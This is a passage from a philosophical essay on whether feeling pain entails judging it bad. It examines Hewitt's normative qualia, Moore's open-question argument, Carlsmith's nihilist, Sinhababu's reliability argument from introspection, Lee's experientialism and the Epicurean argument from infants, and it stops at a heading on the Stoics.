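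In all of these examples, the person has chosen the pain, can usually stop it, and finds it bearable, so the examples are limited evidence about agony. A chilli lover's report that the burn is not bad is not evidence of how she would judge the pain of being on fire. On Klein's theory, her pleasure would end once the pain became too much.

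## Whether feeling bad is the same thing as being bad

A massage client who enjoys an unpleasant ache, and denies that it is bad, would contradict herself if "unpleasant" already meant "bad". Hewitt holds a view close to this. She thinks that when someone burns a hand, the unpleasantness they feel *is* the intrinsic badness of the experience, so they do not need to infer the badness from it. This is the strongest form of the claim that pain forces a judgment, because it leaves no gap between how a burn feels and its being bad. (She later published the view in *The feeling of value* (2016), a book that grew out of her dissertation.)

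Her argument has three steps:

1. All negative experiences, from toothache to grief, have a felt quality in common, however much they differ in other ways.
2. People get their concept of intrinsic badness from feeling this quality, much as they get their concept of how red looks from seeing red. The quality gives the concept its basic content.
3. So it is a conceptual truth, true because of what the words mean, that any experience with this quality is intrinsically bad.

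Philosophers call felt qualities, such as the look of red or the taste of salt, "qualia". Hewitt calls the felt badness of unpleasant experiences and the felt goodness of pleasant ones "normative qualia". She means that these experiences are good or bad pro tanto, which allows other considerations to outweigh them, so she can accept that an hour in the dentist's chair is worth the pain.

The argument depends on the claim about concepts. Suppose badness and the felt quality were the same thing only in the way that water and H2O are. People drank water for thousands of years without knowing what it was made of, and someone who denied that it was H2O would not have misunderstood the word "water". Similarly, a mind could feel badness itself, think clearly, and deny that what it felt was bad. Hewitt's view rules this out only if the felt quality is part of what "intrinsically bad" means.

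### Badness without an object

Evaluativists such as Bain think a pain represents the state of the body as bad. Hewitt denies that the basic feeling represents anything as bad. If it did, an antirealist could agree that pain is the feeling of taking something to be bad, but deny that anything really is bad. On her view, the badness is in the feeling itself, so there is nothing beyond the feeling that it could misrepresent as bad.

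Her main evidence is that people sometimes feel bad about nothing in particular. They may be sad or ill at ease and unable to say why, even after long reflection. She quotes a report that stimulating certain parts of the temporal lobes produces dread in patients who cannot explain what they dread. Stimulating some limbic areas can produce sudden euphoria, even in severely depressed people, and this too seems to be about nothing.

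An evaluativist could reply that a mood represents things in general as bad. Someone who feels that everything is wrong can't point to any particular thing, but the feeling still seems to be about something. So free-floating dread fits Hewitt's view but doesn't rule out evaluativism.

Hewitt also has to explain why people call so many things bad that are not feelings. She thinks they do it by association. Suppose two people see a couple with a large family. One approves of large families and has a pleasant feeling, while the other disapproves and has an unpleasant one. Each then treats the quality of the feeling as a quality of the family. Their opinions determine which feeling they have, but not whether having that feeling is good or bad.

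LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield describe the opposite mistake, in which people attribute the badness of events to the pain that accompanies them. Either mistake would be easy to make, so the fact that people associate pain with bad events can't show whether the badness belongs to the pain or to the events.

### Toothache, grief and boredom

Heathwood and other philosophers have looked for a feeling common to all pleasures and failed to find one. Alan Fuchs, whom Hewitt quotes, could find no common element in the sound of a rock band and the taste of a great wine. Richard Hall made a similar point about the stab of a pin and the dull ache of a bruise. Hewitt replies that a common element need not be obvious, because people notice contrasts in their experience more readily than things that stay the same.

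She also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who suggests that pleasure may be like the volume of a sound. A drum and a flute sound nothing alike, but either can be louder than the other. A listener who couldn't pick out loudness as a separate ingredient of the sound would be wrong to conclude that loudness can't be heard. This is a good answer to people who report that no single sensation accompanies every unpleasant experience. The comparison is imperfect because volume goes no lower than silence, while experiences can be bad as well as good.

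Hewitt has some neuroscientific evidence for the case of toothache and grief, from a review by the emotion researcher Jaak Panksepp. The periaqueductal grey, a brain stem region that helps control physical pain, is also associated with intense sadness. The anterior cingulate cortex, another region involved in pain, seems to contribute to the distress of being excluded by other people. Opiates relieve pain and also reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their companions.

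These results make it more plausible that unpleasant experiences share a common feeling, but they don't establish it. Hewitt accepts that introspection must ultimately settle the matter, and people reach different conclusions by introspecting. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours' *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, told her he did not find it obvious that shame, loneliness, jealousy and physical pain had one property in common. She answered that these experiences have many layers but are similar in one respect.

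Boredom is a harder case. Hewitt says in passing that peacefulness without its positive aspect would be better described as boredom. That makes boredom sound like the absence of something good, but bored people often seem to mind it. She could say that a dull afternoon becomes bad when restlessness sets in, and that the restlessness has a little of what makes toothache awful, though it is hard to know how anyone would check this.

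Whether she is right about boredom may not matter much to the case of the burned hand. If bodily pain and boredom had different unpleasant qualities, people might still get their concept of badness from the quality of bodily pain, and burns would still be bad by definition. A single shared quality matters more for her wider theory, in which what people ought to do depends on the sum of the good and bad in everyone's experiences.

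### Two senses of "bad"

English speakers often call unpleasant things "bad." LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield point out that over-salted food tastes bad, cacophonous music sounds bad, and a toothache is a bad feeling. Carlsmith's nihilist can agree with all of this. He denies only that there is any reason to avoid the toothache. If "unpleasant" and "something there is reason to avoid" are two senses of "bad," then someone who moves from "it feels bad" to "it is bad" has switched from one sense to the other.

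Hewitt anticipates this objection. She says that she equates the two senses of "bad" on purpose, and that people's use of one word for both is no accident. But people can come to use one word for two different things because the things are closely connected. They call a diet healthy because it keeps them healthy. They might likewise call a feeling "bad" because it usually comes with bad things.

Hewitt's thought experiment is a better argument. A scientist is listing every quality found in human experience and has already described the colours, sounds and smells. Two qualities remain, and the scientist realises that the only way to describe them is to call one "good" and the other "bad". Hewitt concludes that an accurate description of these experiences has to be normative, so a statement about how things are can also be a statement about how they ought to be.

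But the scientist could have written "unpleasant", or "what toothache has in common with grief". A nihilist doing the same job would write "feels bad" and think the list was complete. The example may show only that we have few words for this quality and that "bad" is the most convenient.

Hewitt would presumably answer that anyone who calls a feeling "unpleasant", and knows what unpleasantness is like, has already included the normative part. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a feeling of "ought-to-be-ness" in pleasure. She also said that if existence held nothing but suffering, it would be better not to experience anything at all.

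*Book Review* (2021), a blog post about *The feeling of value*, doubts that a feeling of "ought-not-to-be-ness" is exactly the same as pain in the ordinary sense. The blogger finds it hard not to see experiences with this feeling as bad, but thinks something other than the feeling makes them bad.

Hewitt needs two claims to be true of the common quality, first that burns have it and second that whatever has it ought not to occur. If the quality is unpleasantness, nearly everyone will agree with the first claim, but they may not agree with the second. If it is "ought-not-to-be-ness", the second is plainly true, but the first is no longer obvious. People who agree with her about burns may be thinking of unpleasantness at one point in the argument and "ought-not-to-be-ness" at another.

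Hewitt does offer a reason to think that the quality could not be neutral. She argues that someone who sees a lion needs a conscious signal that it is bad news before they can plan an escape. She then asks whether just any felt quality could serve as that signal. If a person's experiences of red and yellow were swapped, bananas would look red, but the person could still recognise them. She doubts that the person would go on as before if everything worth avoiding felt good and everything worth seeking felt bad.

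Hewitt says she has no detailed hypothesis to support this, only an intuition. But even if it is correct, it shows only that unpleasantness is well suited to making people avoid things. An imperativist, who thinks unpleasantness is a command, could agree without calling unpleasantness bad.

### Moore's open question

The best-known objection to definitions of this kind comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be the same as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. That question needs no thought, but people can think for a long time about whether pleasure is good. Moore concluded that the two words have different meanings, and that the same test would rule out any other definition of "good". In the stove example, one can likewise ask whether the burn is bad even after agreeing that it is unpleasant.

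Allan Gibbard gives a version with two imaginary philosophers. Désiré thinks that "good" just means "desired", and Hedda thinks that only pleasure is good. When Désiré says that things other than pleasure are good, he seems to contradict her. But if he means only that people desire other things, Hedda can agree and still deny that those things are good. Her position makes sense, so "good" can't mean "desired".

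Hewitt accepts the principle behind the test, that if two concepts are equivalent, it should make no sense to apply one and withhold the other. She argues that the question about pleasure *seems* open for two reasons unrelated to intrinsic goodness.

People also call things good or bad because of their consequences or because of what they are a sign of. The pleasant taste of cough syrup is bad if it leads a child to drink the whole bottle, and a torturer's pleasure is a sign of a terrible character. Nobody can work out such facts from the meaning of "pleasant", so "Is pleasure good?" is an open question if it is about them. Hewitt thinks that the torturer's pleasure is still good in itself, and that people miss this because they are thinking about his victim.

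Her other explanation is that people confuse an experience with the feelings they have when they think about it. The word "pleasure" may bring back shame for someone who grew up hearing sermons about sinful delights, and afternoons in a café with a book for someone else. The shame makes "pleasure is bad" sound sensible, even though it is not part of the pleasure.

Hewitt then offers a sentence meant to avoid both problems: "All experiences with the phenomenal quality of unpleasantness are intrinsically, unqualifiedly good." She expects most readers to find it at least plausibly incoherent. If Moore and Gibbard are right, she says, readers should not even suspect that it is incoherent.

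The sentence does sound absurd, but hardly anyone who disagrees with her would assert it. The nihilist thinks unpleasant experiences are neither good nor bad, while LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield think the value of such experiences depends on the circumstances. A better test is "This is unpleasant, but it is not intrinsically bad", which sounds much less strange. Hewitt would attribute this to the same confusions. She may be right about some people, but the word "intrinsically" excludes consequences, and a nihilist with a burned hand is presumably thinking about the pain.

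A sentence can also be absurd without being incoherent. Gibbard discusses Philippa Foot's example of a man who insists that clasping his hands is good simply because it is clasping his hands. Gibbard thinks the man has crazy views about what to do but has not mixed up his concepts. Gibbard might say the same of someone who called agony good in every way.

Hewitt answers that we would find this person's choices bizarre and would also not know what he meant by "good". She allows that he would make sense if he were only expressing approval of agony. But she thinks "good" also has a more substantial meaning, in which it refers to a felt quality that justifies approval, and that in this sense he is talking nonsense. Her answer is consistent, but it relies on a meaning that Moore and Gibbard say the word does not have.

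Moore's open-question argument does not refute Hewitt either. Moore later conceded that his supposed proofs that "good" is indefinable were fallacious. David Lewis pointed out that a definition can be correct without being obvious, so people could wonder for a long time whether a correct definition is true. Hewitt's definition could therefore be correct even if people can still question it, but she still has to give a reason to accept it.

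### Whether the definition does all the work

Carlsmith thinks the view is weakest here. He reduces Hewitt's argument for hedonism to two claims: that pleasure has a special way of feeling, of which people are directly aware, and that "goodness" is by definition that way of feeling. Carlsmith is willing to grant the first claim, but he objects that the argument depends entirely on the second, and that nobody is directly aware that the second is true.

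He illustrates this with an imaginary man, Wendell, who thinks the pleasure of his hot bath is good. Wendell is just as sure that Allan wronged Phoebe by putting her into a pleasure machine against her will. A hedonist tells him to keep the first opinion and give up the second, because he is directly aware of the goodness of the bath but not of the wrong to Phoebe. Wendell asks why he should think goodness is the same as pleasantness. The hedonist offers to send him the relevant chapter of Rawlette's book.

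The joke also applies to pain. A person can attend closely to a burn and learn exactly how it feels, but they will not find a definition of "bad" in the feeling. Someone might claim to notice, on reflection, that their concept of badness just is the concept of that feeling. Carlsmith has Wendell reply that this is a very specific theory about where his concept came from, and that introspection alone seems a poor way to test it.

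Even if Hewitt is right about where the concept of badness comes from, its meaning may have changed. A child may first learn about heat by feeling warm, but an adult who says that a stove is hot is talking about the stove, which would be hot even if nobody ever touched it. Similarly, a concept of badness that began with pain could have become a concept of whatever there is reason to avoid.

Carlsmith also finds it strange that people would make the mistakes Hewitt attributes to them. Many people think being betrayed by a friend is bad in itself, even if the person betrayed never finds out. On Hewitt's definition, they are attributing a felt quality to something that nobody feels. She compares this to thinking that the green of our visual experience is in the grass. But grass at least looks green, whereas a secret betrayal does not seem to hurt the way a toothache does.

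The best answer available to Hewitt is that she never needed the feeling to establish the definition. Carlsmith says himself, in a footnote, that his criticism may not count against her for this reason. His main target is the idea that direct awareness of pleasure gives hedonists special knowledge of value. (Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, does rely on introspection, which he thinks reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.)

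Hewitt's own argument for the definition is based on what it would explain. She thinks a realist theory should explain what our concept of goodness is, how things in the world satisfy it, how we could know that they do, and why we are so often wrong. On her theory, a burned person has the concept of badness because they have felt bad before. The pain of the burn fits that concept because it has the same quality, and the person knows this because they feel it. They misjudge other things because of what they associate with those things.

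This is a reasonable way to argue, and it shows that Hewitt's definition is not arbitrary. It might persuade someone who already believes that there are facts about value and wants to know how we could discover them. It is less likely to persuade a nihilist, who thinks that no theory meets all four conditions because there are no such facts to discover. It also doesn't show that pain forces a judgment. To accept the definition, a mind would have to compare Hewitt's theory with its rivals and decide that hers was best, and it could feel the burn without being convinced of that.

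When Wiblin asked Hewitt for the best objection to her view, she said she was strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them. She suspected that this was a mistake, but allowed that it might be true in some way that human minds can't grasp. If "intrinsically good" meant having a certain felt quality, wondering whether the idea was true would be like wondering whether some bachelors are married. Her taking it seriously suggests that her ordinary concept of intrinsic goodness is broader than the one she defines. She could reply that associations mislead her as they do everyone else.

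### What the identity would settle

If Hewitt is right, a mind that felt a burn, had her concept of intrinsic badness, and applied it carefully would have to judge the burn bad. Refusing would mean saying that the experience both had and lacked a certain quality, which is the kind of contradiction that the strongest version of the claim requires.

The mind would still have to apply the concept, and Hewitt does not expect this to be easy. She writes that the link between badness and the feeling is so basic, and so hidden by other associations, that "we cannot expect it to leap to our attention immediately." So even on her view, intelligent adults can feel pain all their lives and deny that it is intrinsically bad, contradicting themselves without realising it.

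A mind could also use "bad" in a different sense, to express opposition to something, or to mean that it interferes with a body's functioning or that there is reason to prevent it. Such a mind could feel the burn, agree that it has the quality Hewitt describes, and deny that it is bad in this other sense, without contradicting itself. Hewitt could still call that sense less basic than hers.

She makes a similar argument against other realists. According to *Book Review*, she rejects theories on which "good" refers to whatever property causes people to use the word, because people on another planet might use it for something else, and then they and we would be talking about different things. Two minds that felt identical pain would also be talking about different things if they did not both take their concept of badness from it.

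Carlsmith suspects that many disputes among people who think value is part of the natural world are verbal in this way. He and the nihilist both agree that unpleasant experiences exist. If Hewitt just means "unpleasant" by "bad", they disagree with her only about the word, and the nihilist can still ask whether he has any reason to take his hand off the stove. If she means that the burn ought not to be happening, the disagreement is real, but she can't settle it with a definition.

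## Whether introspection shows that pain is bad

Hewitt tried to use the meaning of the word "bad" to show that the feeling of a burn is bad. Other philosophers think nobody needs a definition, because a person with a burned hand knows the pain is bad in much the same way they know it hurts, by feeling it and paying attention to it.

Philosophers call direct awareness of one's own experience acquaintance. People don't infer that they are in pain the way they infer from a smell that milk has gone off. On a standard account that Carlsmith quotes, nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist, so a person acquainted with the badness of a burn would be right to think the badness existed. But on the same account, acquaintance involves no judgment or concept. A newborn could therefore be acquainted with the badness of its pain without judging anything, and an adult would still have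 to form the belief that the pain was bad.

### Feeling pain for the first time

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a woman, Mary, who learns every physical truth from inside a black-and-white room, then leaves and sees a red tomato. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, the argument is that she learns something new, what it is like to see red, so the physical truths were not the whole truth.

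In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2009) adapts this argument to value. He argues that someone who experiences pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge. His main target is internalism about practical reason, the view that what people have reason to do depends on their own desires and other motives.

Suppose a doctor was born unable to feel pain but has read everything about it. She knows which nerves carry it, that patients beg for it to stop, and that nearly everyone calls it bad. Surgeons repair her nerves, and she burns her hand. It would be natural for her to say, "So that's why it's bad." An internalist seems to have trouble explaining what she has learned. If pain gives people a reason to avoid it only because they want it to stop, she could have worked out that reason before the burn, since she already knew that people want it to stop.

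An internalist or a nihilist could answer that the doctor has learned what a burn is like and how badly she wants this one to stop, and that this is enough to make the discovery feel momentous. She might just as naturally have said "so that's why they scream", which explains why people avoid pain without implying that they should.

When Mary sees the tomato, she does not seem to learn that red is good or bad. So if the doctor learns that her burn is bad, it can't be just because the experience is new to her. Kahane could say that the burn, unlike the look of red, really is bad. But the burn also gives her a violent aversion, which could make it seem to her that she had discovered a reason.

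The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* lists several replies to Jackson that also apply to the doctor. Some philosophers think Mary learns no new fact and only gains abilities, such as imagining red. If the same is true of pain, the doctor can now recognise and imagine burns but has discovered nothing about their value. Others think Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. This reply suits the doctor well, since she had already read that pain was bad. But if she already knew that fact, internalists may have nothing new to explain.

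In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee defends part of what Kahane needs. Someone might have a purely functional concept of pain, which covers only what causes pain and what pain makes people do. Lee thinks such a person could arguably not work out that pain is bad, because they would not know how it feels. This is plausible if they cannot rely on what other people say. But it shows only that a mind must have felt pain to know in this way that pain is bad. The nihilist has felt pain and wants to know why feeling it should be enough.

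### The argument from reliability

The doctor's apparent discovery could be an illusion, so she needs some reason to trust it. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, offers one. He begins with an argument that would turn everyone into a moral sceptic:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread.
3. So moral error is widespread.
4. When error about a topic is widespread, people should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
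5. If moral error is widespread, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So people should give up all their moral beliefs.

The first premise assumes that moral questions have objective answers, which many antirealists deny. To support the second, Sinhababu describes the end of the *Odyssey*, in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women, partly because they slept with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu also mentions slavery, the treatment of animals, and the many societies that thought genocide permissible or even required.

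Someone might object that these people disagreed with us about the facts and not about morality. Sinhababu replies that factual beliefs are often rationalizations of moral ones. People who already think men should have authority over women, for example, easily believe that women are less intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly how much disagreement his argument needs.

According to the fourth premise, we should use the same kind of caution here that people use on other questions. For example, someone in the twelfth century who heard how much cultures disagreed about the origin of the universe would have been wise to suspend judgment.

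Sinhababu rejects the fifth premise because he thinks one process that produces moral beliefs is still reliable. In this process, phenomenal introspection, people attend to an experience to find out what it is like. It produces only a small share of moral beliefs, so it need not be responsible for much of the error. When he looks at a lemon, he can attend to his experience of yellow and recognise that it is bright. In the same way, he can recognise that an experience is good when he enjoys something, and that things have got worse when he is suddenly in pain. He says that when he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, having something nice to eat or drink convinces him again.

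Sinhababu puts the point in numbers in his essay on naturalistic arguments for hedonism. If a process has produced 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should give it a 95.4 percent chance of being true. Nobody can measure how often introspection produces true moral beliefs without first assuming which moral beliefs are true. Sinhababu therefore relies on its success with other beliefs about experience, such as the belief that sounds have volume, and extends the result to moral beliefs. He compares this to Galileo trusting his telescope about Jupiter's moons because it worked well on earth.

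Sinhababu can also use this to answer evolutionary arguments like Street's. He thinks creatures who couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed few useful beliefs about their surroundings, so natural selection favoured accurate introspection. The belief that pain is bad would then be a by-product of a process that evolved to be accurate.

Even if all of this is right, introspection does not force anyone to judge pain bad. Sinhababu allows that someone who feels guilty about sex may judge sexual pleasure to be bad because guilt influences them more than introspection does. A person brought up to welcome suffering could presumably judge a pain good for a similar reason. Sinhababu would say that both have let an unreliable process overrule a reliable one. His argument therefore supports the more modest reading of the claim about pain, on which a mind could conceivably feel pain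 without judging it bad, but would be making a rational mistake.

### How well people know their own unpleasant feelings

Sinhababu defends the reliability of introspection by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thinks the best way to measure how good or bad an experience feels is to assess it moment by moment. His view is a reason to trust what people say during a pain more than what they say later, but it doesn't show how accurate they are during the pain.

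Sinhababu also points out that even Eric Schwitzgebel, a prominent sceptic about introspection, concedes that people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain. Sinhababu infers that they should also be able to tell what pain is like. But recognising something is often easier than describing it. Many people who can pick out a friend's face in a crowd could not say what shape the friend's nose is.

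Carlsmith mentions several ways introspection might fail. Someone who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. People tend to think they see clearly across most of their visual field, when their vision near the edges is very blurred. These are mistakes about temperature and visual detail, and people may judge unpleasantness more accurately. The stroke patient who could not describe his sensation could still report that it was unpleasant.

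Dretske, in *The Epistemology of Pain*, sides with those who think nobody can be in pain without feeling it. On this view, a person who is too distracted to be aware of a headache is not in pain until they notice it again. Even if this is right, someone could be aware of a pain without being aware that it is bad.

Introspection is difficult to check from the outside. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* discusses imaginary "super-duper-Spartans", who feel pain but never show it in words or behaviour, and actors who can mimic all the signs of pain without feeling any. Comparing people's reports with their behaviour will therefore not always reveal which reports are true.

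Hewitt and her critics can presumably all tell when they are in pain, but they disagree about whether all negative experiences have a quality in common. If disagreement is a sign of unreliability, as Sinhababu thinks, then introspection is less reliable about the nature of unpleasantness than about whether an experience is unpleasant. The claim that unpleasantness is bad looks more like a claim about its nature.

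### Whether introspection finds badness or only unpleasantness

A person with a burned hand might learn from introspection that the pain is unpleasant, but get the belief that it is bad from another source. Similarly, a driver who glances at the fuel gauge and thinks "I should have filled up" sees only where the needle is. Her thought about what she should have done came from somewhere else, and it could be false even though her eyesight is excellent.

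Sinhababu's own moral psychology suggests that this other source could be emotion. He thinks people ordinarily form moral beliefs through their emotions, so that those who feel horror or disgust when they consider something come to believe that it is bad. He regards this process as unreliable because it has produced so much error. People who burn a hand are usually upset about it, and if that is why they think the burn is bad, their belief comes from the process he distrusts. He also accepts that introspection is a poor guide to the causes of our mental states, so they can't easily tell by introspecting whether their belief came about this way.

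Brightness is part of how yellow looks, and everyone agrees that unpleasantness is part of how a burn feels. But this comparison doesn't settle whether badness is also part of how a burn feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes pleasure as presenting itself as good and attractive, and many people would say that pain presents itself as bad. But on Bain's account, the damage seems bad, not the pain.

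Mitchell calls it a phenomenological fact that normal pains are unpleasant. He thinks it is arguably also a fact that they are bad apart from their effects, but adds that this "requires more work to become salient". Part of that work is setting aside fear and injury, which anyone would have to do, but noticing that a burn is unpleasant takes no work.

Sinhababu thinks we should find out whether introspection detects value by introspecting. He quotes other philosophers who seem to have done this, including Shelly Kagan, who writes that the disvalue of pain seems "virtually self-evident" to anyone experiencing it. Such reports are some evidence that introspection detects value, but LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield would presumably not report the same thing.

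Another difficulty is that Sinhababu thinks goodness is identical to pleasure in the way that water is H2O. He accepts that such an identity can hold without being evident, so someone could recognise that a burn is unpleasant without knowing that this unpleasantness is badness.

Sinhababu tries to close this gap with a theory of moral feelings. He proposes that "bad" means whatever horror and sorrow accurately represent, and that horror represents suffering accurately because both are unpleasant. If he is right, anyone who notices that a burn is unpleasant has noticed something bad. But no one could learn that the theory is true just by feeling a burn, so a mind would need further arguments to accept it.

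### Carlsmith's nihilist

The problem is harder for non-naturalists, who think that the badness of a burn is something beyond how it feels. Carlsmith grants that people are acquainted with their experiences, that pleasure has a distinctive feel, and that convictions about the badness of pain are unusually strong. He asks whether those convictions come from an especially secure source.

He tests this with a dialogue about pleasure between a hedonist and a nihilist. The hedonist asks whether pleasure involves positive valence, and the nihilist says that this may be true by definition. The hedonist asks whether pleasure's positive valence is "laid bare" when he experiences it. The nihilist is not sure what this means but goes along with it. The hedonist then asks how he himself could doubt that positive valence has the further, non-natural property of being good. The nihilist asks why he would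 have thought so in the first place. The hedonist then falls back on the fact that pleasure *feels* good, which the nihilist had never denied.

Carlsmith concludes that acquaintance with pleasure gives us more knowledge of what is, but none of what ought to be. He argues that on most non-naturalist views, goodness doesn't cause anything, so people would have the same experiences and beliefs about value even if eating bricks were good instead of pleasure, or if goodness didn't exist. Similarly, if badness is non-natural and causes nothing, a person with a burned hand would yell, swear and think "this is awful" whether or not the burn was bad.

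A non-naturalist might argue that if pain is bad, people who are acquainted with their pain are acquainted with its badness. Carlsmith points out that this works only if being acquainted with something means being acquainted with *all* its properties. A headache may be someone's third this week and caused by too little sleep, but they don't learn either fact just by having it. At most, they learn how the headache feels, and non-naturalists think its badness is something beyond how it feels.

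Non-naturalists could instead claim that introspection also gives direct access to non-natural badness. Carlsmith thinks this is their best option, but he finds it much less plausible than the claim that people know what their own experiences are like. Value would then help explain people's beliefs, which would be hard to fit into a physical world whose events seem to have only physical causes. This view would also seem to predict something about the moral views of aliens and superintelligent AI systems. And if non-naturalists can posit a new way of knowing about pain, their opponents can posit one for other values. For example, Wendell, who is sure that Allan wronged Phoebe by forcing her into the pleasure machine, could say he knows this by rational intuition.

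*Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value* (Stern 2016) grants the hedonist more than Carlsmith does but still rejects this use of acquaintance. Stern argues that pleasant experiences are pleasant because people experience them as good. On this view, the nihilist would be wrong to think that goodness plays no part in how pleasure seems to him. Stern then considers whether acquaintance makes beliefs about the value of pleasure and suffering especially hard to doubt.

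One proposal borrows from naive realism, the theory that a person who sees a tomato is in direct contact with the tomato itself, and says that people have the same contact with the value of their pleasures and pains. The other says that acquaintance with an experience justifies beliefs about its value, just as it justifies beliefs about what the experience is like. Stern rejects both. Against the second, he develops what he considers the most appealing account of introspective acquaintance and argues that it should not extend to value. His conclusion is especially damaging because he accepts that experiences strike people as good or bad. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Stern says he cares deeply whether pleasure and suffering really are good and bad in the way they strike us.

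Naturalists avoid the problem of the bricks because they think badness is part of the natural world. Stern points out that if the value of an experience is just its pleasantness, there is no deep mystery about how people know of it. But naturalists still have to show that pleasantness and goodness are the same thing, so they face the objection that Carlsmith made to Hewitt's definition.

### The same problem for consciousness

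Carlsmith himself sets out the best reply to his argument. Many philosophers think consciousness is something additional to the physical world. If so, it is unclear how a person's conscious experiences could cause them to say "I am conscious." The remark would seem to have purely physical causes, and people would make it whether or not they were conscious. This problem is very similar to the one about value, but few people respond to it by doubting that they are conscious.

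Someone who holds a non-physical view of consciousness, and still thinks people say they are conscious because they are, must assume that the problem has some solution, even if nobody can state it. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to wonder whether the same solution would apply to value. He calls this the "mystery view" and treats it as his main alternative to thinking that value is natural. (Kahane makes a related suggestion, that debates in metaethics and the philosophy of mind may be more closely connected than people in either field would like.)

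Carlsmith argues that the mystery view doesn't help hedonists much, because knowledge of mathematics raises a somewhat similar problem. A solution that covered mathematics, consciousness and value would probably also cover Wendell's belief that Allan wronged Phoebe. This is a good objection to the idea that pleasure and pain are the only things whose value we can know, but not to the weaker claim that people in pain can know their pain is bad, which allows that people know about other values too.

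But the comparison shows only that such knowledge is possible. Belief in consciousness is also much harder to give up than the belief that pain is bad. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* applies the philosopher Richard Cartwright's phrase "irresistible objects of belief" to the claim that one is in pain, when one is. People know this from the experience, not from a philosophical theory. A nihilist whose hand hurts knows that it hurts and doubts only that this is bad. If the belief that pain is bad were equally irresistible, there should be no sincere nihilists.

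### What the feeling entails

Lee tries to avoid the problem of access without defining badness as a feeling. According to what Lee calls metaethical experientialism, facts about what some experiences are like entail facts about their value. Anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is therefore in a position to know that it is bad. Badness need not be the same thing as pain, and other things may be good or bad too. Most philosophers think that no description of how things are could entail a conclusion about value. Lee thinks they have generalized from cases like moral obligation, and that pain is an exception.

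Lee suggests that anyone who doubts that pain is bad press a hand against a hot skillet, or remember being burned, and ask whether anyone having exactly this experience would be having a bad one. The exercise is a fair reminder of what the dispute is about. But Sinhababu allows that extreme emotional states can disrupt people's beliefs about their own experiences, and someone being burned is probably in such a state. Nihilists have also been burned before without concluding that pain is bad. Lee, however, aims only to remove obstacles to admitting the obvious, not to convince the sceptic.

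One of those obstacles is that pain might seem bad without being bad. Lee asks us to imagine discovering that a demon has been feeding us hallucinations all our lives. We would conclude that the tomatoes we saw had never existed, but not that nothing bad had happened when we were in pain. This is a persuasive argument against the view that badness is only something pain represents. But it relies on the pains being real even though the tomatoes were not, and the nihilist already accepts that pains are real.

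Lee also thinks that doubts about introspection are beside the point, because the theory is about what follows from how pain feels, not about how people find out how it feels. This protects the theory from evidence that people misjudge their experiences, but it leaves open whether pain's badness does follow from how it feels. Lee says we can reasonably believe that it does without being able to explain why, just as most people believe that facts about particles settle the facts about larger objects and can't say exactly why. But someone who knew where all the particles in a room were could at least show a doubter that some of them formed something solid enough to hold a plate, and it is not clear what anyone could show the nihilist about pain.

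Lee's most direct argument uses "hedonic inverts", imaginary people whose pains hurt as much as ours but who conclude from the feeling that pain is good. Many philosophers accept that a perfectly rational person could have monstrous moral beliefs, but Lee knows of nobody who has argued that a hedonic invert could be perfectly rational. Lee thinks this is because the feeling itself justifies the belief that pain is bad. The lack of defenders does suggest that beliefs about pain differ from many other beliefs about value. But a nihilist who felt pain, reasoned well and concluded that it was neither good nor bad would be enough to refute Lee, and is easier to imagine than an invert.

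Lee has to say that anyone who denies that pain is bad is denying something they could easily know. But someone may be in a position to know a fact and still reject it after hearing a clever argument, as philosophers have done in denying that tables exist or that anyone knows they have hands. Lee thinks this usually explains why people deny that pain is bad.

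## People who feel pain and deny that it is bad

Lee thinks that people who deny that pain is bad are usually rejecting something obvious because of a clever argument. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome are a good test of this claim. They argued that pain is not an evil, and at least one of them kept saying so during an attack of gout. Their rivals, the Epicureans, thought that nobody who had felt pain needed an argument that it was bad.

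### The Epicurean argument from infants

The Roman statesman Cicero set out both sides in 45 BC in his dialogues *On Ends*. According to *The Loeb Editor's Introduction*, he adapted most of the material from recent handbooks, abhorred Epicureanism, and found the Stoics harsh but admired their strict morality.

In the first dialogue, which Harris Rackham translated in 1914 as *About the Ends of Goods and Evils, Book I*, an Epicurean named Torquatus says that every animal seeks pleasure from birth and recoils from pain as the greatest evil. Animals do this before they have been corrupted, so Torquatus treats their behaviour as nature's own judgment. Epicurus therefore saw no need to prove that pain is to be avoided. He thought people perceive this as they perceive that fire is hot, snow is white and honey is sweet, and that it is enough to point out such plain facts.

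Torquatus admits that the Epicureans themselves disagreed about this. Some thought that people know by reason, as well as by the senses, that pain should be avoided, because the idea is naturally present in every mind. Others, including Torquatus, had noticed how many philosophers argue that pain is not an evil, and decided that the Epicureans needed arguments too. This was sensible, because the Stoics' denial that pain is an evil was already a reason to doubt that badness is as easy to perceive as the sweetness of honey, which hardly anyone argues against at length.

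The Epicureans cited infants to show that people do not merely learn to call pain bad. But a newborn's recoil shows only that pain moves it, and in the second book of *De Finibus* Cicero replies that beasts cannot pronounce any judgment. He adds that a creature nobody has corrupted can still be wrong, just as a stick nobody has bent can grow crooked. The Epicureans therefore needed to show that natural tendencies are reliable as well as unlearned, and some are not reliable, such as babies' tendency to put nearly everything they can reach into their mouths.

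### What the Stoics thought infants want

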